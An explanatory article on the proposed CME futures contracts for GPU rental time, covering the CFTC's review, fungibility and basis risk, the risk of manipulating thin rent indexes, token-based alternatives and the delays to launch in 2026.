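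Carmen Li, who runs CME's partner Silicon Data, said in the announcement that prices for chip time vary dramatically between providers, regions and types of contract. Supporters argue that a market can make chip time uniform by setting a standard.

### Commodities by agreement

Grain is the classic precedent for trading goods that vary as a commodity. No two farms grow identical wheat, but once an exchange defines a grade, a buyer can accept any load that meets it. In August 2026 CME Group compared compute to oil, which people once traded only for immediate sale and now trade through a global futures market. It predicted that its contracts would turn compute into "a standardized, tradable commodity".

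Electricity may be a better comparison, and the CFTC mentions it in a footnote as an earlier example of a good that customers must use as it is supplied. Storage normally ties a futures price to today's price. Suppose oil costs $70 a barrel and storing it for six months, including interest, costs $4. If the six-month futures price were $80, a trader could buy oil now, store it, deliver it later and make a safe profit of $6. Traders would keep doing this until the profit disappeared. Nobody can do this with chip time, because an unused hour can't be saved for later. The futures price of chip time would therefore depend on the rents traders expect, with no stockpile to keep it near today's rent.

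Chip time can't be stored, but that doesn't rule out a market, since electricity is hard to store and electricity futures exist. But a kilowatt-hour does the same work whichever power station produced it, whereas an hour on an H100 with slow links to its neighbours is of little use to a developer who wants to split a model's layers across chips.

In the 1982 opinion that the CFTC quotes, the Supreme Court distinguishes fungible goods from fungible contracts and treats both as necessary for the exchanges it describes. An exchange can make its contracts identical by writing the same terms into each one, but it has much less control over the goods. The CFTC preliminarily believes that compute may still lack fungibility, standardisation and enough liquidity for people to buy and sell without moving the price much. It also says that consensus is "still forming" on what the underlying good should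 be.

### How the planned contracts would work

A futures contract fixes a price today for a later date. With physical settlement, the seller then delivers the good. This would be awkward for chip time, since the buyer might need chips in a particular data centre, beside others it already rents. The CFTC expects most compute contracts to begin with cash settlement, in which one side instead pays the other the difference between the agreed price and the market price on the final date.

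CME plans separate contracts for the H100 and the B200, each representing a month's rent. Both would settle against indexes of hourly rents that Silicon Data publishes. Traders could take positions up to three years ahead, according to *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. At the $1.55 an hour that SemiAnalysis lists for an H100, a contract for a 30-day month (720 hours) would be worth about $1,116. A developer would need about 43,000 contracts to cover the 30.84 million GPU-hours that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B.

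Suppose a start-up will need 1,000 H100s for a month next spring. It buys 1,000 contracts at $1.60 an hour and later rents the chips at the market price. The table shows its costs if its provider charges exactly the index price.

| Index at settlement | Rent paid | Gain or loss on contracts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1,440,000 | gain of $288,000 | $1,152,000 |
| $1.30 | $936,000 | loss of $216,000 | $1,152,000 |

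The start-up pays $1.60 an hour either way. A company that owns chips could sell futures contracts to protect itself against falling rents. Banks that accept chips as security for loans could use the futures price to estimate what those chips are worth.

### When rents and the index move apart

Few customers will pay exactly the index price. For someone who has bought contracts,

final cost per hour = futures price + (own rent − index at settlement).

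The part in brackets is called the basis. If the start-up's provider always charges 30 cents more than the index, the start-up can plan for $1.90 an hour, and the contract works just as well. If the gap widens unexpectedly from 30 cents to 80, the contract doesn't cover the extra 50 cents. A contract can therefore be useful if the differences in rent stay fairly steady, even when chip-hours aren't all worth the same. This condition is much weaker than fungibility, which is the best reason to think compute futures could work even if the CFTC's doubts about fungibility are right.

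It is uncertain whether chip rents meet the condition. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* warns that a contract can fail to protect a customer if its index doesn't track the capacity that customer uses. CME's first announcement described Silicon Data's indexes as benchmarks for on-demand rents, which customers pay when they don't make a long commitment. The CFTC understands that most of the money is in private agreements with unpublished terms. In a shortage, on-demand rents could jump while a chip owner whose customers had signed two-year agreements kept receiving the same rent. If that owner had sold contracts to protect its income, it would lose money on them without receiving any more rent.

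An index provider can correct for some differences by adjusting each rent to a base specification. If H100s with fast links usually rent for 20 cents more than those without, the provider can subtract 20 cents from the rents of those with fast links before averaging. But the premium may change from month to month. During a rush to train large models, it could rise to 60 cents, and if the provider still subtracted only 20, the index would rise even though the rent of the basic chip had not changed.

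Differences between chip models are harder to adjust for, because customers don't agree on which specification matters most. The next table shows what other chips would cost to rent, based on the H100's rent of $1.55, if rents were proportional to either 8-bit arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth.

| Chip | Rent in proportion to arithmetic | Rent in proportion to bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | $1.55 | $2.22 |
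| B200 | $3.52 | $3.70 |
| MI300X | $2.05 | $2.45 |

The H200 is the clearest comparison because it has the same logic as the H100. If one provider offers both chips on the same day and terms, any extra rent for the H200 pays for memory, which a price per FLOP would miss. A rent near $2.22 would mean that customers value the chip almost entirely for its bandwidth. The B200's rent would be less informative, since FLOPs and bandwidth predict nearly the same rent for it.

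AMD's MI300X rents for $1.16 an hour, according to SemiAnalysis, which is 25 per cent less than the H100. A contract priced per FLOP would have valued an hour on the MI300X at 32 per cent more than an hour on the H100.

CME avoids this problem by naming the chip in each contract. Its plan for separate H100 and B200 contracts suggests that it doesn't expect the ratio of their rental prices to stay fixed. If a B200 always rented for 2.27 times as much as an H100, traders could use H100 contracts for both.

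Naming the chip creates a different problem, because chips become outdated. A barrel of oil delivered in three years will be much the same as one delivered today, but an H100 will be three years further behind the newest hardware. A lender that holds H100s as collateral wants protection against the resulting loss of value. A developer planning its 2029 budget will probably be renting newer chips by then, and a fall in H100 rents may be a poor guide to their price.

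### How a few trades could move the index

US law allows an exchange to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". For a cash-settled contract, the CFTC's guidance calls for a settlement price that is reliable, public and timely, and comes from a market with enough trading. The CFTC asks whether any price series for compute meets this standard, and whether it should allow a contract to settle on data it may be unable to check.

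Andrawes Bahou, chief executive of the AI start-up Compute Desk, told the CFTC that he expects people to manipulate indexes based on short-term and on-demand rents. According to 金融界, he said these markets have few trades and little depth, so moving the price is cheap.

A simplified example shows why this matters. Suppose an index is the average rent of 1,000 chips over a month, and a trader holds contracts for 50,000 chips that pay out if the index rises. The trader rents 200 of the 1,000 chips and deliberately pays $1 an hour too much for each:

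- cost: 200 chips × $1 × 720 hours = $144,000
- rise in the index: 200 × $1 ÷ 1,000 = $0.20 an hour
- gain on the contracts: 50,000 × $0.20 × 720 hours = $7.2 million

If the trader overpays by d dollars per chip-hour for R of the V chips in the index and holds contracts for P chips, the contracts gain P × R × d ÷ V per hour and the overpayment costs R × d. The trader therefore profits whenever P is larger than V, meaning the contracts cover more chips than the index does, whatever the size of the overpayment.

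As a defence, the index can cover more rentals, or the exchange can limit how many contracts each trader holds. The CFTC asks how much trading a reference price should require, and how to estimate the supply of compute when deciding whether position limits are necessary. An index provider could also discard extreme prices, but it might then ignore real shortages.

Neither defence works well if the trader is on both sides of the rental. Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, warns that related companies could trade with each other to create the appearance of demand. One company would overpay another with the same owner, so the owner would get the $144,000 back and could profit even from a small position.

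Posted prices are even weaker evidence. The CFTC notes that some compute price series rely partly on providers' advertised rates. A provider could raise its advertised rate without renting out any chips at that price, or move capacity away from a platform whose trades enter the index. *美AI算力期货市场推出遇阻* (2026), from 东方财富网, another Chinese financial site, reports similar worries about unverified quotes from thinly traded retail platforms.

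Bahou objects more to how the index is built than to the idea of trading compute, and Piskorski says compute futures would be useful in principle. If large providers had to report their private agreements to a trusted index company, the index would cover far more chips, and manipulating it would cost more. But a few large companies would still supply much of the market, and their decisions could move the true price as well as the reported one.

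### Chip-hours or tokens

The CFTC suggests that a contract could be based on access to a stated number of inference tokens instead of chip time. This might suit a company that builds an app on somebody else's language model, because it pays for tokens and doesn't need to know which chips produce them.

A contract for tokens would need its own standard. It would have to name a model or define a level of quality, because by the 2N rule a token from an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 billion operations and one from Llama 3.1 405B takes 810 billion. It would also have to fix the prompt length, because tokens that follow a long text take more work. A change of tokeniser could alter how much text each token covers, as it did by 24 per cent between two generations of Llama. The provider might also round the model's numbers to fewer bits, which makes tokens cheaper to produce and possibly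 worse.

Contracts on token prices and contracts on chip rent protect against different risks. When better software lets an H100 produce twice as many tokens, competition may halve the price of a token while the chip's rent stays the same or rises. An app company that buys tokens would want a contract that follows the token price, and the chip's owner would want one that follows the rent. Buyers at different points in the industry buy different things and call them all compute, which may be one reason people don't agree on what the underlying good is.

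### Support for the contracts

The CFTC's request drew more than 100 responses, according to *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026). The trading firms DRW and Jump Trading wrote in support, as did the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Andreessen Horowitz argued that without a US futures market, traders would set the price of compute on scattered platforms or overseas.

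DRW's founder, Don Wilson, expects the contracts to lower the cost of capital, according to Kutler's *Can't Get Enough 'Compute'?* (2026). A lender takes less risk if a data-centre owner has already fixed part of its future income, so it may charge less interest. This is plausible for owners whose rents follow the index, but the contracts offer little to an owner whose customers have signed long agreements, because those agreements already fix its income.

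Several of these supporters could also profit from the market. DRW has invested in Silicon Data, whose indexes would settle the contracts, and plans to have three teams trade those contracts. Jump Trading has formed a team to trade compute and intends to be a market maker, a firm that continually offers to buy and sell. Their plans are some evidence of demand, and a new market needs firms willing to trade in it. These financial interests also give the CFTC a reason to examine how independent the index is, though the investment alone doesn't show that DRW could influence the published rents.

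Li argues instead that companies buying identical GPU capacity have paid "wildly different prices" without knowing who got the better deal. A public benchmark would let the company paying more bargain for a lower rent, and rents for similar chips might then converge. Trading would then make compute more uniform in price, as the comparison with grain suggests, but it would not make H100s and H200s able to do the same jobs. Providers could respond by hiding their discounts, and the CFTC asks how a listed contract would change their incentives to publish rents.

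### The CFTC's review

CME planned to begin trading on 5 October 2026. The CFTC published its request on 21 August, and its chairman, Michael Selig, publicly supported the market. "America cannot win the AI race without a robust derivatives market for compute," he said in a statement that Markets Media reproduced. The request still raised enough questions to make an October launch doubtful.

Duffy complained about the long review, objecting that the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product, according to *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026). Reports from November say only that Kalshi had announced plans for one, so the two products may not be as similar as Duffy suggested. Another exchange operator, Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), has also announced GPU futures without a launch date, according to the Korean report *엔비디아 GPU도 원유처럼 선물거래⋯美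 당국, 출시 연기* (정, 2026).

On 21 September the CFTC told CME that the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues and extended its review by 45 days, to 9 November (金融界, *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变*, 2026). Li replied that extra scrutiny was normal for a new kind of market. In late October Duffy still hoped for approval "sooner rather than later" (Basar, *CME on Track for Record Year*, 2026).

On 4 November, CME agreed to the CFTC's request to wait another 60 days, which would extend the review to about 8 January 2027. CME's condition was that no other regulated exchange could list a similar contract in the meantime. This makes commercial sense because traders tend to go where others already trade, so an exchange that opens second may struggle to attract them.

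Trading in compute futures could start at the beginning of 2027 at the earliest, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 聯合新聞網 in *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫*. A person familiar with the decision told the Financial Times that officials wanted the market to work from the start and would not let Wall Street rush them. The CFTC plans further meetings with the companies that compile the indexes, which could settle whether a rental index is hard enough to manipulate. In that case, the CFTC could approve a cash-settled contract even if an hour on one H100 still can't replace an hour on another.
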